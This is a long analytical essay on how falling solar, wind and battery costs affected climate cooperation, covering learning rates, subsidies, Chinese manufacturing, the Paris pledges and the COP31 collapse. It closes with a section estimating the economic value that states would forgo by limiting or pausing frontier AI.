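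Prices have recently been falling more slowly or have stopped falling. IRENA's solar price was the same in 2025 as in 2024. Rzeczpospolita's *Przełom cenowy na rynku baterii. Co tanieje, a co drożeje?* (2026) reports BloombergNEF estimates that solar rose 6% to $39 and offshore wind rose 12% to $100. IRENA counts projects completed during the year, while BloombergNEF seems to count recently financed ones, which would explain why BloombergNEF's offshore figure is so much higher.

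Battery pack prices fell from $139 in 2023 to $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). They rose 5% after inflation in 2026, but BloombergNEF expects them to fall again in 2027, according to TGRT Haber's *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi* (2026). Demand for grid-storage batteries caused most of the increase. Prices for those packs rose 23%, compared with 2% for electric car packs.

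### What a levelised cost includes

The electricity prices above are *levelised costs*, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life. For solar and wind, which need no fuel, Baumgärtner and Farmer's formula amounts to

levelised cost = (*I* × *f* + *M*) / *E*

where *I* is the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity, *f* is the share of that cost that investors must get back each year, *M* is yearly maintenance, and *E* is the electricity each kilowatt generates in a year. In 2025 an average solar farm cost $667 per kilowatt. If investors need 8% a year and maintenance takes another 1%, the yearly cost is $60. An average farm generates about 1.4 MWh a year per kilowatt, so each MWh costs about $43. If investors want 15% because the country is risky, the same panels produce electricity at $76.

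The formula therefore includes the cost of capital, but a world average hides how much that cost varies between countries. Dardour and colleagues estimate that investors require a return of about 3% a year after inflation in the United States and Australia, and more than 10% in the riskiest economies. Solar farms became about 6% cheaper to build in 2025, but more expensive finance and slightly lower output offset the saving.

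The average also depends heavily on China, which built most of the new capacity. Without China, solar costs $55 and onshore wind $51. In the United States, wind costs $40, electricity from a new gas plant costs about $53, and solar averages $62. On these figures, a utility there that only wanted the cheapest new electricity would choose wind and then gas.

Levelised cost leaves out when the electricity arrives. A country that relies on solar also needs batteries or other plants for the night, and more power lines. IRENA has therefore estimated the cost of solar farms with enough batteries to supply steady power with 95% reliability. At good sites this was $54 to $82 per MWh in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. One project, at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates, will use 5.2 gigawatts of panels and a very large battery to deliver a constant 1 gigawatt at about $70 per MWh. Electricity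 from new gas plants costs $50 to $60 per MWh where gas is cheap and close to $100 in Germany, Italy and Japan, so steady solar power is competitive only in some places. Germany has expensive gas but far less sun than Al Dhafra. Solar farms built to this standard also need another source of power to cover the remaining 5%.

### How the learning rate works

Engineers have long noticed that some products get cheaper by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This pattern is known as Wright's law, and the percentage is the *learning rate*. After *n* doublings,

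cost = original cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

With a 20% learning rate, the cost after five doublings of cumulative capacity is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original. IRENA estimates a learning rate of 34% for building solar farms, which would reduce the cost to about 13% of the original after five doublings.

IRENA's rate for onshore wind is 25%. The world had 6.7 times as much onshore wind capacity in 2025 as in 2010, or about 2.7 doublings, so the formula predicts that building a wind farm should cost 45% of what it did in 2010. The cost actually fell to 41%, from $2,381 to $976 per kilowatt. IRENA estimated the rate from the same projects, so the match is not independent evidence. IRENA's regional rates are more questionable. Its solar rate for Europe is 49%, probably because Europeans were buying panels that had become cheaper through production elsewhere.

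Most technologies don't improve like this. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that coal, oil and gas cost about the same after inflation as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction has only offset the depletion of the easiest deposits. Nuclear power has become more expensive.

It's also uncertain whether production *causes* the fall in cost. Under a rival rule, a general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much anyone builds. If Wright's law is right, a government that subsidises solar panels makes them cheaper for everyone, but if Moore's law is right, it could have waited and paid less. The two rules have predicted past prices about equally well, because solar production grew and costs fell at fairly steady rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of production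 during the Second World War, when governments bought weapons with little regard to price. The study suggests that extra demand did lower costs, although the simple time trend predicted costs about as well.

### Subsidies, factories and treaties

Germany created much of the early demand for solar power, although Japan had subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. A German law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, funded through customers' bills. Other European countries later copied this model. A guaranteed price also makes borrowing cheaper. IRENA's report cites research finding that good long-term contracts can lower the cost of electricity by 30% to 40% through better financing alone.

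Chinese companies built factories to meet this demand and then expanded far beyond it. China now has more than 90% of the world's capacity to make solar equipment. Module prices fell by roughly two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had too much capacity and were selling at close to cost. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's fall in battery prices to similar overcapacity and a switch to a cheaper chemistry, lithium iron phosphate.

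Baumgärtner and Farmer think people give China too much credit for making solar power cheap. Solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese modules reached world markets in large numbers, and about 10 times cheaper afterwards. They attribute half of that last tenfold fall to China, divide 5 by 10,000, and conclude that China accounts for 0.05% of the whole decline. This calculation is misleading because successive price falls multiply. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall is about 17% of the whole decline and about 70% of the decline since 2006. The last tenfold fall also made solar cheaper than coal. Decades of earlier research, much of it for satellites and other small markets, made that possible, but panels in 2005 were still too expensive to replace power stations.

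None of these estimates separates the effect of treaties from that of national policy, though the dates suggest that national policy mattered more. Solar prices had been falling for decades when Kyoto took effect in 2005. The treaty set no emissions limit for China, where most of the factories are, and the United States, which did much of the early research, never joined. But Kyoto's targets gave European governments a reason to pay for solar and wind, and its Clean Development Mechanism helped finance wind farms in China. Treaties probably added to the demand that national subsidies created. By contrast, firms developed CFC substitutes largely in response to limits on CFCs.

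Governments can also withdraw this support. In 2025 the United States restricted its tax incentives for wind and solar, and China began replacing guaranteed prices with market prices. Investment in clean-technology factories has more than halved since 2023.

### The forecast that a fast transition saves money

Way and colleagues used Wright's law to estimate what it would cost to replace fossil fuels quickly. In earlier studies, researchers had tested the method on 50 technologies. They made about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors were about as large as the method predicted.

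Standard energy models had done much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that came to a fall of about 80%, compared with about 23% under the average projection.

They then compared three futures for the world's energy system: a fast transition away from fossil fuels, a slower one, and continued reliance on them. They estimated that the fast transition would cost trillions of dollars less than continued reliance, before counting any benefit to the climate. INET Oxford, the institute where most of the team worked, advertised the saving as $12 trillion. The slower transition would cost more than the fast one because the world would spend longer buying fuel and gain less experience with the replacements.

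Modellers often assume that costs can't fall below some floor. Way and colleagues rejected floors in their 2022 forecast because solar costs had already fallen below many of them. Farmer co-wrote that forecast, but he and Baumgärtner now expect onshore wind to level off at about $35 per MWh. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing and connecting them hasn't fallen, apparently because bigger turbines are harder to put up. IRENA's world average is already $33, so this floor can't apply to China, though it may well apply to countries with Western costs.

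If solar and wind kept growing at their recent rate, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Their growth therefore has to slow, and under Wright's law their costs would then fall more slowly too. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that this would leave solar electricity at $12 to $15 per MWh in 2050 instead of $8, which is still very cheap. The forecast for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen, is weaker because Way and colleagues had few years of data on them, prices had fluctuated, and the method performed less well.

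Prices since 2022 have mostly supported the forecast for solar and batteries. Offshore wind has done badly, and recently financed British projects cost 69% more than those of five years earlier. Solar prices have been flat for the past two years, but this is weak evidence against a long-run decline because manufacturers had just cut their prices almost to cost. Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026) says BloombergNEF still expects solar to become up to 30% cheaper by 2035. That would be a much slower fall than in the 2010s.

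### Old power stations and new demand

The finding that 90% of renewable projects are cheaper than fossil fuels compares new plants with new plants. The owner of an existing coal plant has already paid to build it, so a solar or wind farm that replaces it has to cost less than the coal plant's fuel and upkeep alone. According to IRENA's report, new wind farms with batteries now do in several large economies, including China, Germany and Britain. Where they don't, closing a coal plant early still has a net cost, even if nobody would build a new one.

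Much of the new clean power also goes to meeting growth in electricity demand. Suppose a country generates 100 units of electricity, half of them from coal, and demand grows by 5. If solar supplies all 5, coal's share falls below 48%, but the country burns as much coal as before. China added 440 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025 and still gets nearly half of its electricity from coal. IRENA credits renewables with avoiding 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, but it is comparing against a hypothetical world that burned more coal and gas, so the figure doesn't show that emissions fell.

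Old plants are also useful in a crisis. When the closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up gas prices in early 2026, Thailand restarted some of its coal capacity.

### Uses without a cheap substitute

The table gives rough shares of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The figures for power and road transport are 2019 figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the others are approximate.

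| Use | Share of emissions | Main substitute | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat production | 23% | Solar, wind and batteries | Often lower for new plants |
| Road transport | 10% | Electric vehicles | Competitive for many cars, less so for heavy trucks |
| Steel | About 5% | Hydrogen in place of coal | Higher |
| Cement | About 5% | Capturing the carbon dioxide | Higher |
| Aviation | About 2% | Synthetic fuel or biofuel | Higher |
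| Farming, without deforestation | About 11% | Changes in feed, fertiliser and diet | Varies, and only partial |

Cheaper batteries have made the biggest difference to cars. A 60 kilowatt-hour pack, enough for a medium-sized car, costs about $6,200 at the 2026 average price for electric cars, compared with about $88,000 at the 2010 price. Outside China, packs for buses and commercial vehicles still cost about twice as much per kilowatt-hour as car packs.

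Cheap electricity helps much less with steel, because steelmakers use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore as well as for heat. Hydrogen can replace the coal, but making it without emissions takes a great deal of electricity and electrolysers to split water. Airliners are hard to run on batteries because a kilogram of jet fuel holds around 50 times as much energy as a kilogram of battery. Fuel made from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide would work in existing engines but would cost much more than jet fuel.

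Cement makers heat limestone, which releases carbon dioxide from the rock itself, so even a kiln that ran entirely on solar power would emit more than half as much as before. Cement makers could capture and bury the gas, but Way and colleagues found that the cost of carbon capture had not declined in 50 years of commercial use.

Most of the warming caused by farming comes from two gases, methane from cattle and rice fields and nitrous oxide from fertilised soil. In the working-paper version of their forecast, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) concluded that a fast energy transition could limit warming to 1.5°C only if countries also controlled emissions from sources such as farming.

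## Whether cheaper clean energy eased climate cooperation

Cheap clean energy could slow the growth of emissions, lead governments to promise larger cuts, or help them reach agreements that commit each country to more than it would have done anyway. A country that buys solar panels because they are cheap can slow its emissions growth without promising larger cuts or entering such an agreement. Since 2015, emissions growth has slowed, national pledges have improved a little, and talks on deeper commitments have mostly stalled.

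The main climate treaty in these years has been the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Kyoto set a target for each rich country, whereas Paris lets every government write its own pledge and sets no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined, including China and India. They may have joined because clean energy had become cheaper, or because joining committed them to very little.

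### Slower growth in emissions

Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report. If the earlier rate had continued, 2025 emissions would have been roughly 8% higher than the 58.4 billion tonnes UNEP estimates.

Clean technology very likely explains some of the difference. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that since the Paris Agreement, renewable capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar seven times faster. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) adds that coal and oil supply grew more slowly than projected. But cheap technology doesn't explain the whole difference, because the pandemic also cut emissions in 2020, and UNEP's review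 of more than 220 climate policies found that many had reduced emissions.

Emissions haven't clearly peaked either. Total emissions were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, but only because estimated emissions from land use fell, partly due to a milder wildfire year. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%.

Much of the growth in clean energy happened for reasons unrelated to any treaty. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, largely because households and factories wanted to avoid expensive, unreliable grid electricity. China restricted coal burning around Beijing after 2013 because residents were breathing the smoke. European governments sped up wind and solar projects after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas deliveries. Cleaner air and less imported fuel add to a country's own benefit, *b*, which is very small for most countries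 if they count only the effect on the climate.

### Pledges that follow the technology

The table compares the latest pledges with the path that UNEP says would exceed 1.5°C by as little as possible. On that path, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries carry out their pledges in full | 5% to 8% lower | 11% to 15% lower |
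| On the path with the smallest overshoot | 18% lower | 45% lower |

Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, or 2.6°C if countries fully delivered their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If they also met their net-zero targets, most of which are decades away, warming would be about 2.1°C.

Comparisons with earlier years are difficult. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put warming under the pledges at 2.3°C to 2.5°C, down from as much as 2.8°C a year earlier, though it found that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". The forecast rose to 2.6°C in 2026, which NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

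The shortfall in 2035 looks smaller than before. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's summary, gives it as 16 billion tonnes. It would be 25 billion tonnes against the 1.5°C path that UNEP used the year before. UNEP dropped that path because it assumed cuts would start in 2020, which didn't happen. Countries would have to cut 6 billion tonnes more than they have pledged, about a tenth of current emissions, even to stay below 2°C.

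China and India are the best evidence that cheap technology leads to stronger pledges. In 2015 India promised that 40% of its power capacity would be non-fossil by 2030. It raised the target to 50% in 2022 and reached it in 2025, although coal still generates most of its electricity because coal plants run for more hours than solar farms. China promised 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar by 2030 and reached that in 2024. In 2025 it promised to cut emissions to 7% to 10% below their peak by 2035, its first pledge of an absolute cut, and to reach 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar. Neither government seems likely to have made these pledges at the solar prices of 2010.

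But these pledges may have changed very little. China had about 1,800 gigawatts of wind and solar at the end of 2025, so it could reach 3,600 by adding 180 a year for ten years, less than half of what it added in 2025. Such weak targets seem to be common. In a thread on the 2026 report, the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) wrote that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends would deliver. Many other countries need stronger policies to meet theirs. A government that pledges less than it already expects to happen isn't committing to do anything extra, so other countries have little reason to offer anything in return.

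### When a technology makes a treaty unnecessary

Economists have modelled how a cheaper technology could have this effect. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) builds on a 2006 paper by Barrett. Its model resembles the earlier example of ten states. When a country adopts a clean technology, every country gains 1, including the adopter. A country adopts without a treaty once adoption costs it no more than 1.

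Barrett treated the cost of adoption as fixed and concluded that a treaty about a breakthrough technology would generally do no better than a treaty about emissions, since countries would free ride on both. Hoel and de Zeeuw let research lower the cost. Let *N* be the number of countries and *M* the total research spending that brings the cost of adoption down to 1. If the countries split the research equally, each ends up with

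*N* − 1 − *M*/*N*

which is positive as long as *M* is less than *N*(*N* − 1), or 90 with ten countries. Suppose *M* is 40. Each country spends 4 on research and 1 on adoption, and receives 10, so it gains 5. A country that kept its 4 would leave the research unfinished. Nobody would adopt the technology, and the country would end up with 0 instead of 5. No treaty or penalty is needed to keep countries paying.

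However, doing nothing is also stable, because a single country won't pay 40 for a benefit of 10 if no other country is paying for research. Real governments have more reason to hold back than those in the model, because they don't know that their own contribution will decide whether the research succeeds. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg, in *Non-cooperative and cooperative climate policies with anticipated breakthrough technology*, find that countries may free ride twice, by leaving both the emission cuts and the research to others. When research needs more than the critical amount, Hoel and de Zeeuw get Barrett's result, in which only a small group joins and its members barely break even.

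Barrett allowed an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more countries adopt them. Suppose adoption costs 6, but the cost falls by 1 for every other country that has already switched, to a minimum of 0.5. Once six countries have switched, each of the other four can pay 0.5 for a benefit of 1, and nobody gains by switching back. A treaty would only have to get the first six to switch. In conference slides, Barrett (2022) applied similar reasoning to climate policy, arguing for technology standards and strategic research and listing the falling prices of solar, wind and batteries among the successes so far.

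Germany and a few other countries paid high prices for solar panels early on. If buying panels really does make later ones cheaper, those purchases helped Pakistan later buy cheap panels without having promised anyone anything. Sharing clean technology may even reduce treaty membership. In a model summarised by the London School of Economics, 40% fewer countries join an agreement if it shares its clean technology with outsiders, because countries can benefit without joining. The outsiders later adopt the technology, though, and all countries end up better off.

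### Domestic losers and the American withdrawal

These models give each country a single cost and a single benefit, but within a country these fall on different people. In 2020 the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that fights between domestic winners and losers hold back climate policy more than free riding between countries does. As Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) summarise the reasoning in *Comment*, if free riding were the main problem, governments would match each other's policies and would do little without an agreement to stop free riders. Aklin and Mildenberger found neither pattern.

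Aklin and Mildenberger's two findings could both be true even if free riding were widespread, so this test is weaker than it looks. In the example of ten states, a state that restrains itself bears a cost of 6 and gets back 1, whatever the other nine do. A free rider therefore has no reason to match the others' restraint, and a state whose cost is below 1 would restrain itself without any agreement.

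The argument about domestic losers holds up better, and the United States is the clearest example. It joined the Paris Agreement under President Obama, left under President Trump in 2020, rejoined under President Biden in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. Presidential election results can explain these reversals, but solar and battery prices can't, because they mostly fell throughout.

Alongside the withdrawal, the Trump administration has ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned, relaxed fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles and ended tax credits for solar and wind, according to Scripps News. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. Rising electricity demand and a rebound in coal power drove the increase. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the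 improvement in the warming forecast.

The United States is also the world's largest producer of oil and gas, and a substitute that saves a buyer money can cost a producer much more. Suppose it costs $20 to produce a barrel of oil that sells for $70. If an electric car replaces that barrel and saves the driver $5, the producer loses $50 in profit. The producer could instead cut the price to $60 and keep the customer. Clean energy therefore has to compete with the price oil could fall to, which is well below its current price.

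*The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published by the British Academy, observes that the costs of climate action are concentrated among fossil-fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent climate policy. Coal companies, unlike DuPont, have no head start in making the replacement for their product. The International Energy Agency expected the world to still invest about $1.1 trillion in fossil fuels in 2025, half as much as in clean energy.

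### Fossil fuels and finance at the UN talks

The parties to the UN climate convention decide by consensus at their annual meetings, so a few determined objectors can block a decision. In Dubai in 2023, they agreed to transition away from fossil fuels. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, they could not agree to include a roadmap for that transition in the final decision, and Brazil pursued it as a voluntary initiative.

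COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, went worse. The proposed Antalya Pact acknowledged that the world would exceed 1.5°C of warming and mentioned carbon capture, but not fossil fuels. Opponents feared that carbon capture would become an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and that the pact failed.

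Accounts differ on who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group that blocked any language on fossil fuels and a majority that refused a text without it. The New Indian Express's *COP-out* names Saudi Arabia and Russia among the opponents of stronger language. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and claim that the groups opposed to the roadmap included more than 100 developing countries. They rely partly on unnamed sources, and their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries. The European Parliament's researchers work for one of the parties to the dispute. The countries never voted, so outsiders can't easily check either count.

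If Chatterjee and Kung are roughly right, many of the opponents were fuel-importing countries that should gain from cheap solar power. They report the complaint that the EU had turned to Africa for gas while asking others to give up fossil fuels. High borrowing costs were another obstacle, because they cancel much of the saving from cheap panels.

Poorer countries also want help adapting to floods, droughts and heat, which cheap solar panels don't provide. In 2025 rich countries backed a goal of tripling this adaptation finance by 2035. In Antalya the parties couldn't agree on the baseline for tripling it, and the draft pact left out a proposed figure of $120 billion. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund started with $240 million at most. Rich countries could pay for cooperation on ozone with a tiny share of their budgets, which they can't do for climate change.

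The meeting did reach agreement on 36 agenda items, many of them procedural, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries set a goal of getting 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035, up from about a fifth of the world's energy today, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Cheap solar power and batteries probably made that goal easier to support. The goal also doesn't require countries to promise to burn less coal or oil, which fossil fuel exporters resist.

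Carbon capture shows that a possible substitute can also divide countries. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* models machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air at a high but constant cost, and finds that their availability can significantly increase cooperation on ordinary emission cuts. The model assumes everyone knows that the machines work and what they cost, but in Antalya many delegates doubted that anyone would build carbon capture at the scale promised. UNEP's path back to 1.5°C depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP isn't sure this can be done.

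### Tariffs on the substitute

Cheaper clean energy has created a trade conflict larger than any the ozone negotiators faced, because China makes most of the equipment. In 2024 the United States raised its tariffs to 100% on Chinese electric cars, 50% on solar cells and 25% on car batteries. The EU added duties of up to 35.3% on electric cars made in China, on top of its usual 10%. In 2022 India put a 40% duty on imported solar panels, even as it was trying to build more solar farms.

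A tariff makes the substitute more expensive for the country that imposes it, which raises that country's net cost of restraint. Tariffs are probably one reason why solar electricity costs more in the United States than the world average. Governments have accepted the extra cost to protect their factories and to avoid relying on China. A domestic industry may also help climate policy, because its owners and workers will lobby to keep it. It is hard to say whether that makes up for the higher prices.

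Relying on China for panels is less dangerous than relying on another country for oil. A country that loses its supply of panels can't build new solar farms, but its existing ones keep running for decades, whereas drivers run short within months if the supply of oil stops. Manufacturers that rely on Chinese supplies face a greater risk. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, several foreign carmakers had to halt production lines.

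The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions punished countries that stayed outside the treaty, whereas most tariffs on clean technology penalise countries for selling the substitute too cheaply. The nearest climate equivalent to Montreal's restrictions is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. This reduces the advantage of producing in a country without a carbon price. Many developing countries complained in Antalya that the EU had imposed the mechanism unilaterally. Barrett had warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack legitimacy, and recommended separate but linked agreements for different gases instead. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs, agreed in 2016, is one such agreement, and it has done better than the general climate talks.

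### How much the price explains

There is little causal evidence that cheaper clean energy eased climate cooperation. Pledges became somewhat stronger as clean energy became cheaper, but over the same years storms and heatwaves got worse, China grew richer and climate activists won elections in some countries. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's view that the Paris Agreement helped spur renewable energy, so the agreement may also have affected clean energy prices.

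Researchers have measured the effects of some individual policies. Barrett's slides cite estimates that a carbon tax in British Columbia cut manufacturing emissions by 4%, and that the EU's carbon market cut emissions by 3.8% between 2008 and 2016. Another study he cites found that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by 7% in the countries with targets but at best had no effect on the world's total, because production moved elsewhere. Because these studies measure only the policies' effects, they can't show whether cheaper technology led governments to adopt the policies.

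A better test would compare countries that gained different amounts from cheaper solar panels. Panel prices fell for almost everyone at once, but a sunny country with low interest rates gained much more than a cloudy one or one that investors consider risky. If lower costs lead to more ambitious pledges, the countries that gained more should have strengthened theirs more, after allowing for income, fossil-fuel exports and changes of government. Researchers would also have to compare each pledge with what the country was going to do anyway, since China's solar target would otherwise look like a large concession.

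Cheap substitutes seem to have reduced the need for cooperation on new power stations more than they made cooperation easier. Where solar or wind is the cheapest option, a government loses nothing by choosing it, whatever its rivals do. This helps the climate a great deal, but it leaves diplomats with the cases where somebody still has to pay, such as closing working coal plants, cleaning up steel, compensating miners and replacing oil exporters' income. The failure in Antalya is therefore not good evidence that cheap technology did nothing for diplomacy, because the same governments would have had even more to disagree about if solar panels still cost what they did in 2010.

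## The economic value states would forgo by limiting frontier AI

Forecasts of what AI will add to the world economy range from about 1% of output over a decade to growth with no clear upper bound. A state that limited frontier AI would forgo only part of this, because it could keep using the models it already had. Its loss would be the difference between its output without the limit and its output with it. This difference is *V* − *S* in the formula for the net cost of restraint, where *V* is the value of the forbidden models and *S* is the value of the permitted ones.

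Few people have tried to measure the economic value states would forgo by limiting frontier AI. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asks how much the world would lose per year if frontier training stopped but people could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of this question. Most published forecasts instead compare a world with AI to a world without it.

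The loss also depends on what the limit covers. A limit on use gives up particular applications immediately, while a limit on training keeps existing applications but holds back improvement. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) argues that a pause could cover only AI research, chip design and related programming, where AI might speed up its own development, while protein research, mathematics and ordinary software continued. The essay goes too far in calling almost all scientific discovery safe. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that a bad actor could use a powerful AI to hack a virology lab.

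Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that caps compute and points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under it. *S* would therefore grow while the treaty was in force.

### What a one-year delay costs

Suppose the world produces $120 trillion a year, and frontier AI would add 0.1 percentage points to growth each year for ten years. By the end, output would be 1% higher, or $1.2 trillion a year. If a limit delays AI's contribution by a year, output is $0.12 trillion lower in each of ten years and then catches up, so the delay costs $1.2 trillion in total. If AI would add a full percentage point to growth, the delay costs about $12 trillion. Both sums ignore discounting and the growth the economy would have had anyway.

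A permanent limit would cost the same amounts every year from the tenth year on. Treating the whole future value of AI as the cost of a one-year pause therefore overstates that cost many times over.

A one-year pause may delay some advances by less than a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose supply of compute keeps growing while it waits. The next advance arrives a year late, but later advances slip by less because the laboratory partly catches up. Catching up reduces the economic loss from the pause, but it may be dangerous. The paper cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that unused compute could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement ended.

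### Growth forecasts and their assumptions

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast, predicting that AI would add about 0.06 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He treated the economy as a set of tasks and estimated how many of them AI could do more cheaply. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, contrasts his "nontrivial, but modest" effect on GDP with Goldman Sachs's forecast of 7% over ten years. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, but according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu still expects companies to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1% to 1.5%.

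Other researchers have used the same approach and reached much higher figures. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, using records of what people do with its model Claude. Anthropic's estimate may be too high, because people presumably bring Claude the tasks it does well and because Anthropic sells AI. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites the economists Aghion and Bunel, who also estimated 0.7 points after questioning some of Acemoglu's choices.

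Most experts seem to expect something in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 560 people that ended in February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records. The other respondents were members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, whereas official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Even in a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

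It may seem odd that machines better than people at most things would add about one percentage point to growth. Jones and Tonetti's explanation is *weak links*. Producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and a huge improvement in some of them doesn't help much if the others are as slow as before. If AI made a group of tasks infinitely productive, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

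where *s* is the group's share of GDP, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, but it would more than triple with σ at 0.75. Much of the disagreement about growth therefore comes down to a number that nobody can yet observe for an economy full of advanced AI.

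In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if automation continues its historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. If machines improve everywhere as quickly as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and optimists to weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from an investor's blog, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner.

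Models of explosive growth usually rely on a feedback loop. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is an integrated assessment model, the type Nordhaus and Boyer used for climate change. In this model, investment in compute for AI development can lead to more automation of tasks and higher economic output, some of which can pay for more compute. Users can change the assumptions, so the model is better for seeing what explosive growth would require than for judging how likely it is.

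### Sytsma's comparison of tools and agents

Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) comes closer to measuring the cost of a limit. It compares two simplified futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI can replace them, and the number of AI workers grows as computing gets cheaper.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. On average, the economy grew by 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, and by 2045 Agent World's economy was 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few extreme runs pull these averages up. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points, which would make Agent World's economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

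He also calculated the value of a one-year change in the date when AI agents can start to multiply. At a discount rate of 8%, the median value is 60% of a year's GDP, or roughly 5% for each month. The results vary widely, with 5% of the runs below about 20% of GDP and 5% above about 380%.

A limit that ruled out AI agents until 2045 would need to bring safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to be justified. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few model runs with very large gains. Sytsma considers this a relatively modest price for avoiding a catastrophe. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the required benefits would be 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

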